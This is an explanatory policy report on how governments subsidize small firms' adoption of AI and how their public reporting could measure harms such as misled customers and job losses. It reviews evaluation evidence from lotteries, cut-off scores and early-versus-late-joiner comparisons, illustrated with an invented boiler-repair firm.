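# How Public Reporting on Subsidized AI Adoption Could Detect Harm

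## What AI-adoption programs pay for and what they report

Governments subsidize firms' adoption of artificial intelligence with grants, vouchers, cheap loans, discounts, free computing credits and training. They aim most of this support at small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which means firms with fewer than 250 employees in the United Kingdom and, in one Canadian scheme, up to 500. The usual argument is that small firms lack the money, the skills or a clear idea of what the tools are for, and that the whole economy gains if they catch up. Canada, the United Kingdom, the United States and New Zealand all had such programs in 2026.

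The agencies that run AI-adoption programs mostly report uptake, meaning how many firms joined a program or began using the subsidized tool. Uptake figures don't show whether the tool hurt anyone. The tool might mislead the firm's customers, or lead the firm to cut jobs, hours or hiring, which economists call worker displacement. It might also leave the firm unable to cope with a shock such as an outage, a price rise or the vendor's collapse, because the staff can no longer do the work without it.

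Marlow Heating is an invented firm that repairs boilers. It has 20 employees, four of whom answer the phones. About 100 calls come in each day, and the staff miss 30 of them. The owner is thinking of buying an AI agent that answers calls, quotes prices and books engineers. The telecoms company BT sells a similar product, AI Receptionist, which answers customer calls around the clock. Under a British scheme that began in December 2026, BT offers it at half price for six months, as Faisal reported in *UK Gives Small Firms Free AI Training and 95% Discounts* (2026).

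### Who pays, who chooses and who bears the risk

Under a matched grant, the government and the firm share a project's cost. NORCAT, an innovation centre in Northern Ontario, offers small firms up to $20,000 in matching funds, along with mentoring and workshops, through its *Regional AI Integration Initiative (RAII)*. *Canada Can't Subsidize Its Way to AI Adoption* (Wang, 2026), an essay for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, reports that Singapore covers up to half the price of tools that officials have pre-approved. A voucher is similar to a grant, but the firm can spend it only with approved suppliers. South Korea's AI voucher, launched in 2020, matches small firms with vetted suppliers and helps fund their projects.

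A firm that takes a subsidized loan eventually repays it in full, on easier terms than it would get elsewhere. A single program can offer both grants and loans. In March, the Atlantic Canada Opportunities Agency (ACOA) announced a $49,500 grant for Bulletproof Solutions, a New Brunswick company that wanted expert help with integrating AI, and $124,500 in repayable funding for CKF Incorporated in Nova Scotia, for training and new business tools (ACOA, *Projects supporting the growth of Atlantic Canada’s artificial intelligence ecosystem*, 2026).

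Discounts and free credits work differently because they are tied to one vendor. The vendor lowers its price for some months, or a program hands out prepaid use of the vendor's service. Training may involve no AI tool. An earlier British pilot, the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund, paid half the cost of staff courses and nothing toward AI products, according to The Law Society's *New funding for SMEs to receive training on AI technology*. Governments often combine training with financing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) encourages this in *Suggested policy measures for the United Kingdom*, judging that financing has stronger effects when skills support comes with it.

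| Instrument | Who pays | Who chooses the tool | Who loses money if the tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched grant | Government and firm, often half each | The firm, sometimes from an approved list | Both, in proportion to what they put in |
| Voucher | Mostly government | The firm, among approved suppliers | Mostly government |
| Subsidized loan | The firm, over several years | The firm | The firm; the lender if the firm cannot repay |
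| Discount | The vendor at first, then the firm | The vendor, by deciding what to discount | The firm, mainly in time and switching costs |
| Free credits | Government, vendor or both | The program, by picking the vendor | Whoever funded the credits |
| Training | Government, often with the employer | Often nobody; otherwise the trainer | Government and employer, in wasted hours |

The last column covers money only. Marlow's customers and phone staff run risks under all six instruments, and they sign none of the agreements.

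The form of support also determines who holds information about adoption. An agency that pays Marlow a grant has an application, an invoice and the vendor's name. If Marlow takes a discount instead, the vendor knows when the firm signed up, how much it uses the agent and when it cancels. The government learns these things only if it made sharing them a condition of the offer. A shift from grants to vendor discounts therefore tends to leave the government with less information.

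### The programs of 2026

In June, Canada published a national strategy, AI for All, which pledges more than $2.3 billion (all Canadian sums here are in Canadian dollars), according to HRD's *Federal government releases national AI strategy putting workforce transformation at the centre*. The main target in *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from the federal industry department (ISED), is to raise the share of businesses that have adopted AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034.

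The 12 percent figure is Statistics Canada's estimate of the share of businesses that used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. ISED also puts adoption among SMEs at about 8 percent, and reports that nearly half of SME owners have experimented with generative AI. Adoption among Canadian small businesses is therefore about 8 percent or close to 50 percent, depending on what counts as adopting. A government could get much of the way to 60 percent by loosening the definition, so even an uptake target means little without a written definition of what a firm must do to count.

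Two programs provide most of the direct support for small firms. LIFT is a $500 million financing program from the Business Development Bank of Canada, a state-owned lender, for SMEs that want to build AI tools into their operations. The Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative works through Canada's regional development agencies. It began in 2024 and offers grants, repayable financing or non-repayable contributions, depending on the agency, according to the OECD's entry *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative (RAII)* (2026). On October 13, 2026, the government opened applications for a further $500 million over five years, bringing the initiative's total to $700 million, according to *Government of Canada expands support to adopt and commercialize artificial intelligence* (2026) from FedDev Ontario, the regional agency for southern Ontario.

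The initiative serves firms that adopt AI, Canadian firms that sell it, and organizations that connect both with specialist help. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Federal government invests in Quebec health-tech firms* (2026), the government announced $13.5 million in July for 63 organizations in Quebec, an average of about $214,000 each. The total includes $500,000 that the health-technology company Thorasys must repay.

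Britain launched a £200 million fund in June to train businesses' staff and help firms adopt and scale AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026). On December 1 the government added the SME Technology Adoption Accelerator, which gathers offers from 17 technology and finance companies on one government website. According to Faisal, the offers include 95 percent off Xero's accounting software for six months, 75 percent off Intuit's QuickBooks for a year, six more months of free ChatGPT Enterprise for participants in eBay's own program, and free AI coaching from Microsoft. Some offers are trials that turn into paid products, so firms pay more later.

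Much of this package does not involve AI. The 95 percent figure in the headlines applies to bookkeeping software, and a future count of participating firms will be a poor measure of AI adoption unless the government reports each offer separately. Britain also aims to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030, at least two million of them in SMEs, according to Startups.co.uk's *Free AI training offered to 10m workers* (2026).

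In the United States, the Small Business Administration (SBA) runs the $25 million Main Street AI Accelerator with the AI developer Perplexity. The program offers up to 100,000 small businesses $250 each in computing credits, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *SBA Sees AI as the ‘Great Equalizer’ for Small Businesses*. If all 100,000 businesses receive the credits, that will use up the whole $25 million, and any money for finding out what they did with the credits would have to come from elsewhere.

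State governments have programs too. In October, Wisconsin announced $6.6 million for 84 employers to train more than 3,800 people in AI and other skills, according to WisBusiness' *Evers, DWD announce $6.6 million in AI workforce development grants* (2026). These figures measure only uptake. The US Economic Development Administration (EDA) asks for somewhat more. In a round of grants for industry-led training, it pays at most 60 percent of a project and requires every recipient to monitor outcomes as well as deliver courses.

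New Zealand's advisory pilot is the smallest of the national schemes. It gives small businesses $15,000 grants for AI, and the government has extended it by six months to mid-2027, according to interest.co.nz's *Small business AI grants scheme extended to mid-2027*.

### Output, outcome, impact

Evaluators distinguish between what a program delivers, what happens afterward, and what the program caused. Suppose the AI agent costs Marlow Heating $20,000 and a matched grant pays half. The *output* is what the program delivers, here a $10,000 grant and an installed agent. An *outcome* is a later change at the firm or among the people it deals with. For example, a year later Marlow misses 10 calls a day instead of 30, and two people work on the phones instead of four.

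The program may have caused only part of the second change. Suppose one of the four phone staff had planned to retire and the owner had never meant to replace her. Without the grant, Marlow would have had three people on the phones and no agent. That is the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened to the same firm, workers or customers without the program. The *impact* is the difference between the outcome and the counterfactual. Marlow has two people on the phones instead of three, so the program eliminated one job, although a before-and-after comparison would show a loss of two.

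Marlow either gets the grant or does not, so nobody can observe the counterfactual directly. Evaluators have to estimate it from other firms, and most of the difficulty in evaluating business support is finding firms that are similar enough.

*Additionality* is the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without the subsidy. Officials most often raise it when discussing spending. Marlow put in $10,000 of its own, so the program can truthfully report a dollar of private investment for every public dollar. But if the owner had already decided to buy the agent at full price, the purchase would have no additionality. The grant would have moved $10,000 from taxpayers to Marlow, letting it spend that much less of its own money.

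If Marlow would have bought the agent anyway, it would also have gone down to two phone workers anyway, and the program's impact on jobs is zero. Low additionality makes a subsidy wasteful, but it also means the subsidy causes little harm. The agent can still harm people, such as customers it quotes a wrong price, whoever paid for it. To learn whether AI tools are hurting people at the firms it supports, a program has to compare those firms with what they would be like without the tools. To learn whether the subsidy added to that harm, it has to compare them with what they would be like without the subsidy.

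### What Ottawa's three figures can show

With its October announcement, the federal government published the regional initiative's results since 2024: 218 projects, more than 1,100 jobs created or maintained, and $1.77 of additional investment for every federal dollar approved. Blake reported these figures in *Feds Add $500 Million CAD to AI Funding* (2026) and objected that they do not necessarily show whether the businesses became more productive, profitable or competitive. The figures also do not reveal harm, for reasons that differ from one figure to the next.

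The 218 projects are an output. They show that the agencies found recipients and made awards, but not how many firms use AI. Some recipients develop and sell AI, and one of ACOA's was a university campus. An intermediary such as NORCAT passes support on to many small firms, so a single award may represent dozens of adopters. The number of firms with new AI tools could be well below or well above 218, and the number of customers who now deal with those tools is unknown.

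The figure of 1,100 jobs, roughly five per project, appears to measure an outcome, but how well it does so depends on whether the agencies counted people on payrolls or added up forecasts from application forms. The total also combines jobs "created" with jobs "maintained", which are very different. Agencies can count created jobs, but calling a job maintained means claiming that it would have disappeared without the project, which is the hardest part of the total to check.

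Eligibility rules weaken that claim. In an earlier round in southern Ontario, FedDev Ontario's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative* was open only to businesses with at least five employees and three years of operations, backed by financial statements. Such established firms would probably have kept most of their staff without help.

Worse, the total includes only gains. Suppose Marlow, having gone from four phone workers to two, hires one technician to look after the agent, which leaves it with 19 employees instead of 20. On a generous reading of the rules, it can report one job created and 18 maintained, adding 19 to the national total even though the firm shrank by one person.

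The $1.77 is what officials call leverage. It suggests that recipients and their backers were willing to put up money, and so that the projects were not pure grant-seeking. But where an agency requires a firm to match its contribution dollar for dollar, the first dollar of the $1.77 would appear however good or bad the project was. No one knows how much of the rest would have been spent without the subsidy. A higher ratio may even accompany more harm, since the ratio rises when a firm like Marlow spends more on automating its phones.

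### Job gains without job losses

Ottawa expects AI adoption to create 250,000 new jobs by 2031, based on OECD modelling. ISED gives the figure as "up to" 250,000 in the strategy's list of outcomes and "over" 250,000 in its chapter on skills. The government produced no comparable projection of job displacement, which Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, described as too difficult to predict, HRD reported.

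He is partly right. To forecast losses, a modeller has to guess how quickly the tools will improve, which tasks employers will hand over, and whether they will then dismiss people, stop hiring or find the staff other work. But a forecast of gains rests on much the same guesses. When Marlow hires a technician and lets a phone worker go, both decisions follow from the same purchase, so a model that can forecast the first should be able to give some estimate of the second. Without published figures for losses as well as gains, the public can't work out the net effect.

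Even if job losses at subsidized firms are hard to predict, a government can count them afterward with payroll records and a comparison group. If anything, a government that cannot forecast the losses has more reason to measure them.

The strategy does commit Ottawa to track the labour-market effects of AI through a Statistics Canada measurement program. That may well show what is happening to clerical work across the country. It can say whether the subsidies contributed only if Statistics Canada also knows which firms received them. (Unions had asked Ottawa to bar publicly funded companies from cutting jobs, and the final plan contains no such rule.)

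### The five parts of a harm measure

ISED cites a harm measure once in the Canadian strategy, for CHARTWatch, an AI system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that monitors patients' vital signs and warns staff hours before a patient deteriorates. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 percent after the hospital turned it on, according to a study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*. Measuring that drop required a definition of unexpected death and the hospital's patient records. Nobody keeps comparable records of people who got a wrong price from a heating company's phone agent.

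To build a harm measure, a program has to specify the event, the number exposed to it, the comparison, the data source, and the delay before the harm shows. Misleading customers is a good test case, and the numbers can come from Marlow.

The event a program counts has to be defined narrowly enough that two people looking at the same case would agree on whether it happened. "Consumer deception" is too broad, but a program could count cases where the agent quoted a price and the firm then charged more for the same job. A narrow definition leaves out other kinds of deception, such as an agent passing itself off as human, so a program may need to count several events separately.

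Dividing the number of complaints by the number of people exposed gives a complaint rate. Marlow's staff used to answer 70 calls a day, and the firm now answers 90 with the agent. If the agent misleads callers as often as staff did, complaints will still rise by about 29 percent because the firm answers more calls. A program that published only the number of complaints would make the agent appear to mislead callers more often than staff did. A count can also make a problem look small, as when a program reports 40 complaints but only 500 customers spoke to an agent.

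The comparison shows whether the rate is unusual. A hard winter brings heating firms more emergency repairs, surprise bills and angry customers, whether or not they use an agent. Comparing Marlow's rate this January with the January rate at similar firms without an agent is therefore much more informative than comparing it with Marlow's own rate last July.

How much harm a report detects depends on its data source. Complaints come only from customers who noticed the higher price and thought it worth writing about. Matching a sample of recorded calls with the invoices that followed would also find customers who never noticed, but it would cost much more and raise obvious privacy problems. One method can find many times as much harm as the other at the same firm, so a figure published without its source can't sensibly be compared with anyone else's.

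Reporting schedules most often fail to account for delay. Marlow's customer hears the price in January, gets the bill in February and complains, if at all, in March. A phone job may disappear a year or more after the agent is installed, when someone leaves and the owner does not advertise the post. An outage that leaves Marlow without bookings on the coldest day of the winter may come in the third year, or never. An agency that closes its files twelve months after payment will record few complaints, hardly any lost jobs and probably no shocks, and some of those counts will be low only because it stopped looking too early.

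The same five parts apply to the other harms. For displacement, the event might be a phone job that Marlow cuts or leaves unfilled. The exposed group is the four people who held those jobs when Marlow began using the agent, and payroll records are the natural source. For shocks, the event might be a working day when the firm cannot take bookings because the agent is down, and the exposed group is all the firms that route their calls through it. Ottawa's figure of 1,100 jobs counts an event of sorts, but has no published comparison or number exposed.

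### The case for counting uptake

Agencies still have good reasons to publish uptake. An agency that pays grants already has the number in its accounts, and ministers can announce it the week the money goes out. Publishing uptake also spares small firms extra paperwork. Marlow's owner has no compliance department, and a two-hour questionnaire would offset a fair share of the benefit of $250 in credits. Heavy reporting would also drive some firms away, probably the smallest first, and losing the businesses a program most wants to reach would itself be a harm.

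Uptake figures can also show, without a comparison group, that a program is failing because few firms want what it offers. Britain's Help to Grow: Digital offered small firms half off approved software, but it had spent barely 7 percent of its budget of nearly £300 million when the government scrapped it, as Wang recounts. Under the earlier Canada Digital Adoption Program, more than 15,000 businesses received grants to write a digital plan, but only about 5,000 took the loans meant for carrying the plans out.

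Wang concludes that Canada should judge LIFT and the regional initiative by how many firms put AI to use, not by how much money they distribute. That would be a clear improvement on counting awards, and it would have revealed the 10,000 unused plans early. But it measures only uptake. Marlow passes Wang's test on the day its agent takes the first call, even if the agent misquotes the price to one caller in fifty.

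A higher count is therefore compatible with more harm. In some firms the harm is part of the attraction, because an agent that lets the owner do without two salaries is easier to sell than one that does not. The count can still supply one of the five parts of a harm measure, the number of people exposed, but only if the agency records which firms are using the tool, for what task, and with how many customers and staff, rather than just how many firms signed up.

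## Evaluation designs that gave credible findings on business support

Measuring harm requires a good comparison, which is hard to find. Governments faced this problem long before AI, when they evaluated subsidized business advice, training and research vouchers. Most of those evaluations did not solve it, but a few did, and an AI program could copy their designs.

### Why applicants look better than other firms

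The easiest comparison, between firms that took the support and other firms of similar size, is usually misleading because owners who apply for a program tend to be the ones who already plan to expand. Evaluators call this problem self-selection.

In 2004 and 2005 the Dutch government used lotteries to give small firms vouchers for research at universities and similar institutes. Lemmers, Roelandt and colleagues (2019), in *Innovatievouchers zorgen structureel voor meer innovatieactiviteiten*, followed the applicants through official business records up to 2016. About half of the firms in their 2004 data still existed at the end, a survival rate some 10 percentage points above the average for all Dutch firms, although most of these applicants had lost the draw. Winning raised the chance of survival by 3 to 4 points. An official who compared winners with average firms would have credited the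 voucher with about 13 points, most of which came from differences between firms that applied and the average firm.

Self-selection can also hide harm. Suppose Marlow Heating's owner is ambitious and would have hired two people this year, but hires only one after buying the AI agent. Other heating firms in the area hire nobody. Compared with them, Marlow seems to have gained a job through the program, although it would have gained two without it. Self-selection can exaggerate harm too, because firms in trouble also look for help. Comparing them with healthy firms would attribute to the tool a decline that began before anyone installed it.

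### The What Works standard

*Business Advice* (2016), the What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth's review of publicly funded advice and mentoring, kept 23 of the 690 studies it gathered. It graded evaluations on a five-level scale, according to how well the comparison approximated what would have happened without the program, and excluded those below level 3.

| Level | What the evaluator compares | Studies kept |
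|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supported firms with others, or the same firms before and after, with no adjustment | None |
| 2 | The same, with adjustment for things like firm size or the state of the economy | None |
| 3 | The change at supported firms with the change at similar unsupported firms | 19 |
| 4 | Firms that a rule or accident sorted almost at random, such as those on either side of a cut-off | 0 |
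| 5 | Firms that a lottery sorted | 4 |

A level 3 study can control for a firm's age, size and sector but not for the owner's drive, which no database records, so self-selection may still distort most of the 23 studies. The reviewers also had doubts about the starting year used in eight of the 19 level 3 studies.

Fourteen of the 23 studies found a positive effect on at least one outcome, and five found no effect on any outcome. This is a generous test, because a study that checks five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 percent threshold has about a 12 percent chance of finding at least one positive effect by luck. The results for jobs were weaker. Of 17 studies, six found gains, eight found no effect and three had mixed results. No study reported a clear loss of jobs, but if ambitious firms were more likely to seek advice, the studies could have missed some losses. The review also left out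 grants and loans, so it provides little evidence on subsidies for buying tools.

It is normal for so few studies to remain. The same centre, also known as What Works Growth, reports that its reviews often start with more than 1,000 studies and end with between 16 and 80.

### Lotteries

In a randomized trial, chance decides which applicants get support, so ambitious owners should be about as common among the firms that get it as among those that don't. Any later difference between the two groups should therefore come from the support. The design fails if more firms drop out of the data in one group than in the other, if the unsupported firms get the same help elsewhere, or if the groups are so small that they differ by chance.

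A Dutch voucher lottery worked as a randomized trial, although the government had not planned one. The rules allowed a lottery for subsidies only when one day's applications exceeded the budget, and on September 17, 2004, 1,044 firms applied for 100 vouchers worth up to €7,500 each. A notary drew the winners. *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?* (Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg, 2006) used the losing firms to estimate what the winners would have done without a voucher. Out of every ten vouchers, eight paid for research that the firm would not otherwise have commissioned, one paid for research that would have happened anyway, and one went unused.

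Those results came from telephone interviews with 71 percent of the winners but only 48 percent of the losers. This could have caused non-response bias, the error that arises when firms that answer a survey differ from those that don't. If losers who had commissioned research were more willing to talk, the true effect of the voucher was larger than the estimate; if they were too busy to talk, it was smaller. A later survey by Cornet, van der Steeg and Vroomen (2007) suggested that the effect was "once-only", since winners worked with public institutes no more often than losers over the next year and a half. But half of the 2004 winners did not respond to that survey.

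Official records covered a longer period and showed more favorable results. Lemmers and his colleagues linked 93.5 percent of the applicants from both years to the national business register, a total of 3,617 firms. Winners employed 10 to 12 percent more people than losers throughout the period. After seven years they also recorded about 12 percent more hours of research and development. The differences in turnover and productivity were too uncertain to support a conclusion. Roelandt and van der Wiel (2020), in *The long-term impact of Dutch innovation vouchers*, argue that the register's great advantage is that evaluators don't have to rely on what firms report about themselves.

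About 30 percent of the winners never redeemed their vouchers, but the researchers rightly still counted them as winners. Firms chose whether to redeem, so dropping those that didn't would have brought back the selection bias that the lottery removed. Including them makes the average gain smaller than the gain among firms that used their vouchers. If an unused voucher has no effect, a 12 percent gain across all winners implies a gain of about 17 percent (12 divided by 0.7) among those that used theirs.

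The employment result is still somewhat suspect. The gain appeared within two years of the draw and hardly grew afterwards, while the increase in research hours became statistically clear only after seven years. It is hard to see how a €7,500 voucher could raise employment by a tenth before it had much effect on research. Chance may have played a part, since winners averaged 19 employees and losers 16 in the survey after the first draw. Lemmers and his colleagues adjusted for broad differences in size, so this may not explain the employment gain, but a lottery guarantees equal groups only on average over many draws.

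Closed firms are also hard to measure, because they have no employees to count. Lemmers and his colleagues corrected statistically for firms that had vanished, but the Innovation Growth Lab still urges caution on this point in its summary of the research. *The effectiveness of public support for high-potential businesses*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a planned follow-up of a British voucher trial that will instead count a firm's turnover as zero in every year it is inactive. That rule is better for detecting harm, because the average then includes the firms that did worst.

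### An effect that faded

*Creative Credits* (Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues, 2013) describes a lottery that the innovation foundation Nesta ran in Manchester in 2009 and 2010. Winning firms got £4,000 to spend on creative services, such as design or advertising, and had to add at least £1,000 of their own. According to the team's later journal article, *Experimental approach to industrial policy evaluation*, 672 eligible firms applied and 150 received a credit. Of those 150, 96 percent went ahead with their project, compared with 12 percent of the firms without a credit that answered the first survey.

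The researchers then asked both groups, six and twelve months after the projects ended, what they had done in the previous half-year.

| | 6 months: no credit | 6 months: credit | 12 months: no credit | 12 months: credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product or service | 55.9% | 72.4% | 63.0% | 70.8% |
| New process | 47.2% | 63.8% | 51.0% | 47.7% |
| Average sales growth | 6.4% | 7.5% | 4.7% | 7.8% |

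The gaps in innovation were statistically significant at six months, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps so large, but none was significant at twelve months. If Nesta had stopped after the first follow-up, it could have reported a clear success.

The gap in new products narrowed mainly because firms without a credit caught up. Consistent with this, some credit holders told interviewers that the money had let them start sooner on something they already meant to do. The gap in sales growth widened between the surveys, but sales vary so much from firm to firm that the difference could still be due to chance. What Works Growth took the results at face value and concluded that the credits had no long-term impact. That may be right, but a trial of this size could easily have missed a moderate effect on sales, good or bad.

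Many firms also stopped answering the surveys. Of the firms that answered the first survey, 78 percent of the credit holders and 52 percent of the others were still taking part by the last. The researchers checked whether the firms that left had looked different at the start and found no pattern. That check can't show what happened to them afterward, including whether any stopped answering because they went out of business during the year.

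### Seventeen trials, five positive results

Between 2018 and 2022 the British government tried to make trials routine. Its Business Basics Programme spent £6.4 million on 32 projects that encouraged small firms to adopt technology and better management, and more than 3,500 firms took part. Phipps and Fuller (2024), in *Unpicking the Productivity Puzzle*, report that 17 of the projects began as randomized trials. Eight of these gave an answer to at least one of their main questions, and five produced evidence of a positive effect. Most of the rest recruited too few firms, received too few survey responses or were disrupted by the pandemic. These included the trial closest to today's AI subsidies, in which the Greater London Authority compared events about AI tools with one-to-one advice and a voucher.

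The five positive results mostly concern what managers knew, intended or did soon after the support. After an online course from the training company Notion, managers spent about 14 percentage points more of their time coaching staff. The Business Boost workshops raised awareness and use of management tools by 2.2 points on an eight-point scale, but did not change firms' formal planning or their plans to invest. Family firms in the Evolve Digital program scored half a point higher on four-point scales of confidence with technology and inclination to adopt it.

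The other two trials give weaker evidence because their 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly the range of effects that fits the data, reach zero or slightly below. One evaluated a course at City, University of London, that taught owners to test their business ideas scientifically. The other evaluated a set of online events for manufacturers in Lancashire. It found that more firms finished the program, but the project team did not systematically measure the main outcome it had chosen. On a strict reading, three of the 17 trials found a clear benefit.

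The City trial also produced the results closest to a warning of harm. The value added by the trained firms was about £1,400 lower than that of firms on an ordinary business course, with an interval running from £7,400 lower to £4,550 higher. That interval is much too wide to show harm or to rule it out, yet the trial counts as one of the program's successes.

Officials had hoped to trace the longer-term effects through tax records, but Phipps and Fuller judge only two or three of the trials suitable. Notion gave its course to the comparison firms as soon as the trial ended, which was fair to them but left no comparison group for later. Business Boost has no data identifying its participants. Either problem would make it harder to detect job losses in a trial of AI phone agents, since those losses may take more than a year to appear.

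### Cut-off scores

Many agencies dislike drawing lots because a weaker application can win over a stronger one. Agencies that score applications and fund the best can instead use a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. If the cutoff is 70, a firm that scored 71 and one that scored 69 are probably much alike, except that only the first got funding.

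The key assumption is that nothing else changes at the pass mark. It fails if assessors raise favored firms from 69 to 70, or if another program uses the same score to award its own support. Even when it holds, the result applies only to firms near the pass mark, and an agency needs many such firms. If an AI tool does the most damage at badly prepared firms with scores of 40, a comparison at 70 won't detect that harm.

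Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) used this design to study applicants that the US Department of Energy had ranked for small-business research grants. An early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10 percent to about 19 percent, and also increased its patents and revenue. These are strong results from records that an agency creates anyway, but the design is rare in business support. None of the 23 studies in the What Works review reached level 4. All the full-scale trials on the Business Basics shortlist proposed random allocation, although the rules also allowed cut-offs.

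Matched grants and vouchers suit the method, provided the agency keeps the scores and business numbers of the firms it rejects. Free credits and vendor discounts that go to any firm that signs up have no pass mark, so evaluators need another comparison group.

### Early joiners and late joiners

If a program accepts nearly everyone, evaluators can use a pipeline design, which compares firms that joined early with firms that joined later, over the period before the later firms started. All of these firms eventually chose to take part, which removes much of the self-selection bias.

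British evaluators used this design to study Help to Grow: Management, a training program that business schools deliver to small-business leaders. Help to Grow: Digital, the software discount that the government scrapped, was a separate scheme. *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2026), with analysis by the research company Ipsos for the Department for Business and Trade, covers 8,310 firms that enrolled between June 2021 and March 2025. The Office for National Statistics matched 7,665 of them (92 percent) to official records of turnover and employment. The evaluators took hourly pay from a national survey of earnings.

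A difference-in-differences calculation compares changes between early and later participants. Suppose turnover rose by 5 percent at firms that took the course in 2021 and by 7 percent over the same period at firms that would take it in 2024. The estimated effect is 5 minus 7, or minus 2 percentage points. This assumes that turnover would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the course. Evaluators can partly test this by checking whether growth was similar in the years before. The assumption fails if the keenest firms join first, or if firms join early because they have just had a bad year.

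Staggered entry, with firms starting the course in different years, complicates the estimate. The standard method, two-way fixed effects, can compare firms taking the course with firms that have already taken it. If the course's effect grows over time, the earlier firms' outcomes are still changing because of it, and the estimate is wrong. The Ipsos analysts avoided this by estimating a separate effect for each year's entrants and then averaging those effects.

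The analysts also compared firms that finished the course with firms that dropped out after attending less than half of it. Dropouts had shown the same interest at the start, but they may have left because they were struggling or no longer needed help. The mix of industries also differed, with 23 percent of finishers in professional and scientific services, against 16 percent of dropouts. The analysts reduced such differences by giving more weight to dropouts that resembled the finishers in size, past growth, sector and region.

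#### The first estimates and the final ones

A preliminary analysis in summer 2025 used only firms that had answered a telephone survey six months after the course. The survey got responses from 1,955 firms, or 39 percent. The evaluators concluded that firms that had benefited were probably more likely to answer, and that the early estimates were "not robust".

The evaluators later calculated weights that gave less influence to the kinds of firm most likely to respond and more to the others. Weighting can correct only for observed differences, and these were very small. Before the program, respondents and non-respondents had similar turnover, employment and turnover per worker. If the firms that responded were the ones that gained most from the course, adjusting for size or sector would not have corrected for that. The main results therefore rely on official records, which cover firms whether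 or not they answered the survey.

Those records show no clear effect. In the comparison of early and late joiners, turnover was 2.4 percent lower than it would have been without the course, with an interval from 6.2 percent lower to 1.5 percent higher. Employment was 0.4 percent higher, with an interval from 1.6 percent lower to 2.5 percent higher. Hourly pay was 4 percent higher, with an interval that also included zero. The comparisons with dropouts also showed no clear effect on turnover, employment or hourly pay. Without adjustment for firms' earlier size, the analysts would have found a significant 4.7 percent fall in turnover, but they discounted that figure because the two groups had not been moving in parallel beforehand.

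The survival results looked better, with firms that dropped out 1.3 percentage points less likely than finishers to stay in business from 2021 to 2024, and 1.2 points less likely from 2022 to 2024. The evaluators read this as a benefit of finishing the course. Both differences narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. A simpler explanation is that an owner whose firm is about to fail has good reason to stop attending classes.

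A pipeline design, which compares early joiners with later ones, can't show whether a program affects firm survival, because a firm that joined in 2024 must have survived until then. An AI program that relied on this design alone could not detect whether its tools were putting firms out of business.

The null results cover a short period. The latest records ran to the 2022–23 financial year, only about two years after the program began, and that period included the end of the pandemic and an energy crisis. The evaluators say that productivity gains usually take at least five years. Participants' feedback, however, suggested that the course had improved how they managed their firms. An agency that published only this feedback would have reported a success that did not appear in the firms' accounts.

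The employment estimate shows no gain, but it is still useful for judging job losses. It makes an average loss of more than about 1.6 percent unlikely, which is a third of a job at a firm with 20 employees. However, a few firms could have large losses even if the average across thousands of firms is small. Unlike Marlow's agent, a management course also doesn't directly replace anyone's work.

### Lookalikes and before-and-after figures

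Most programs have no lottery, pass mark or usable queue, so their evaluators usually turn to matching, which pairs each supported firm with an unsupported one that has similar recorded characteristics. Matching works if the data include everything that affects both whether a firm applies and whether it grows, but they don't include an owner's ambition. The managers of Business Basics refused to fund projects that would rely on matching or difference-in-differences. In one of the funded projects, researchers set up both a hand-matched comparison group and a random one, and Phipps and Fuller cite the result as showing that the usual methods can mislead.

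A before-and-after comparison is weaker still, because it assumes nothing else would have changed. Valbonesi and Biagi (2016), in *Incentivising Innovation and Adoption of ICT*, a European Commission report on technology vouchers, suggest comparing voucher firms with eligible firms that did not receive a voucher or, failing that, with the voucher firms' own past, which is a much worse option. They also advise agencies to choose the comparison when they design the program, which costs far less than trying to find one afterward.

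The evidence on South Korea's AI vouchers includes results from both methods. The program has supported more than 1,000 projects since 2020, and the OECD describes the evidence for it as robust. Some of it combines data from the voucher agency's management system with official statistics. These data show average productivity gains rising from 37.6 percent in 2020 to 45 percent in 2023, defect rates down by more than 40 percent every year, and 864 full-time jobs created by 2023. These figures have no comparison group and cover years when many firms were recovering from the pandemic, so they show that firms with vouchers improved but not that the vouchers were the reason.

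The Gyeonggi Research Institute produced stronger evidence by comparing voucher firms with non-participants. Sales grew by about 30 percent relative to the comparison firms, and employment by about 6 percentage points. These effects lasted at least three years. The institute had headcounts going back to 2015 and controlled for fixed differences between firms and for events that affected all firms in a given year.

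The comparison has three weaknesses. The non-participants come from a database of companies with their own research laboratories, so the findings have little bearing on a boiler-repair firm. The voucher firms had to find a supplier, apply and win, and under the main track's 2025 rules officials judged applicants on their readiness for and commitment to digital upgrading. Firms chosen this way would probably outgrow firms that never applied, even if the voucher had no effect. The researchers also used two-way fixed effects on a program that admitted new firms every year, a combination the Ipsos analysts took care to avoid.

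The OECD acknowledges that early adopters may have been more innovative to begin with, but argues that the long period covered by the data reduces this problem. The long period helps with differences that stay constant, such as one firm always being larger than another. It helps much less if voucher firms were already about to grow faster, which is often why a firm applies.

A 6-point gain in employment doesn't prove that subsidized AI is harmless to jobs. If voucher firms would have grown 8 points faster than the others anyway, the vouchers reduced their employment growth by 2 points, and the published figure would still be plus 6. The Korean results don't show that this happened, but the design can't rule it out.

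### Which of these studies could have found harm

None of these evaluators set out to measure harm. The Dutch, British and Korean studies tracked employment, so they would have detected large enough job losses. The Dutch and Help to Grow researchers also tracked survival, a crude sign of whether firms can cope with trouble. It captures only the worst outcome and does not show whether a subsidized product or service contributed to it. None of the researchers asked the firms' customers whether they had been misled, or recorded what happened when a supplier let a firm down.

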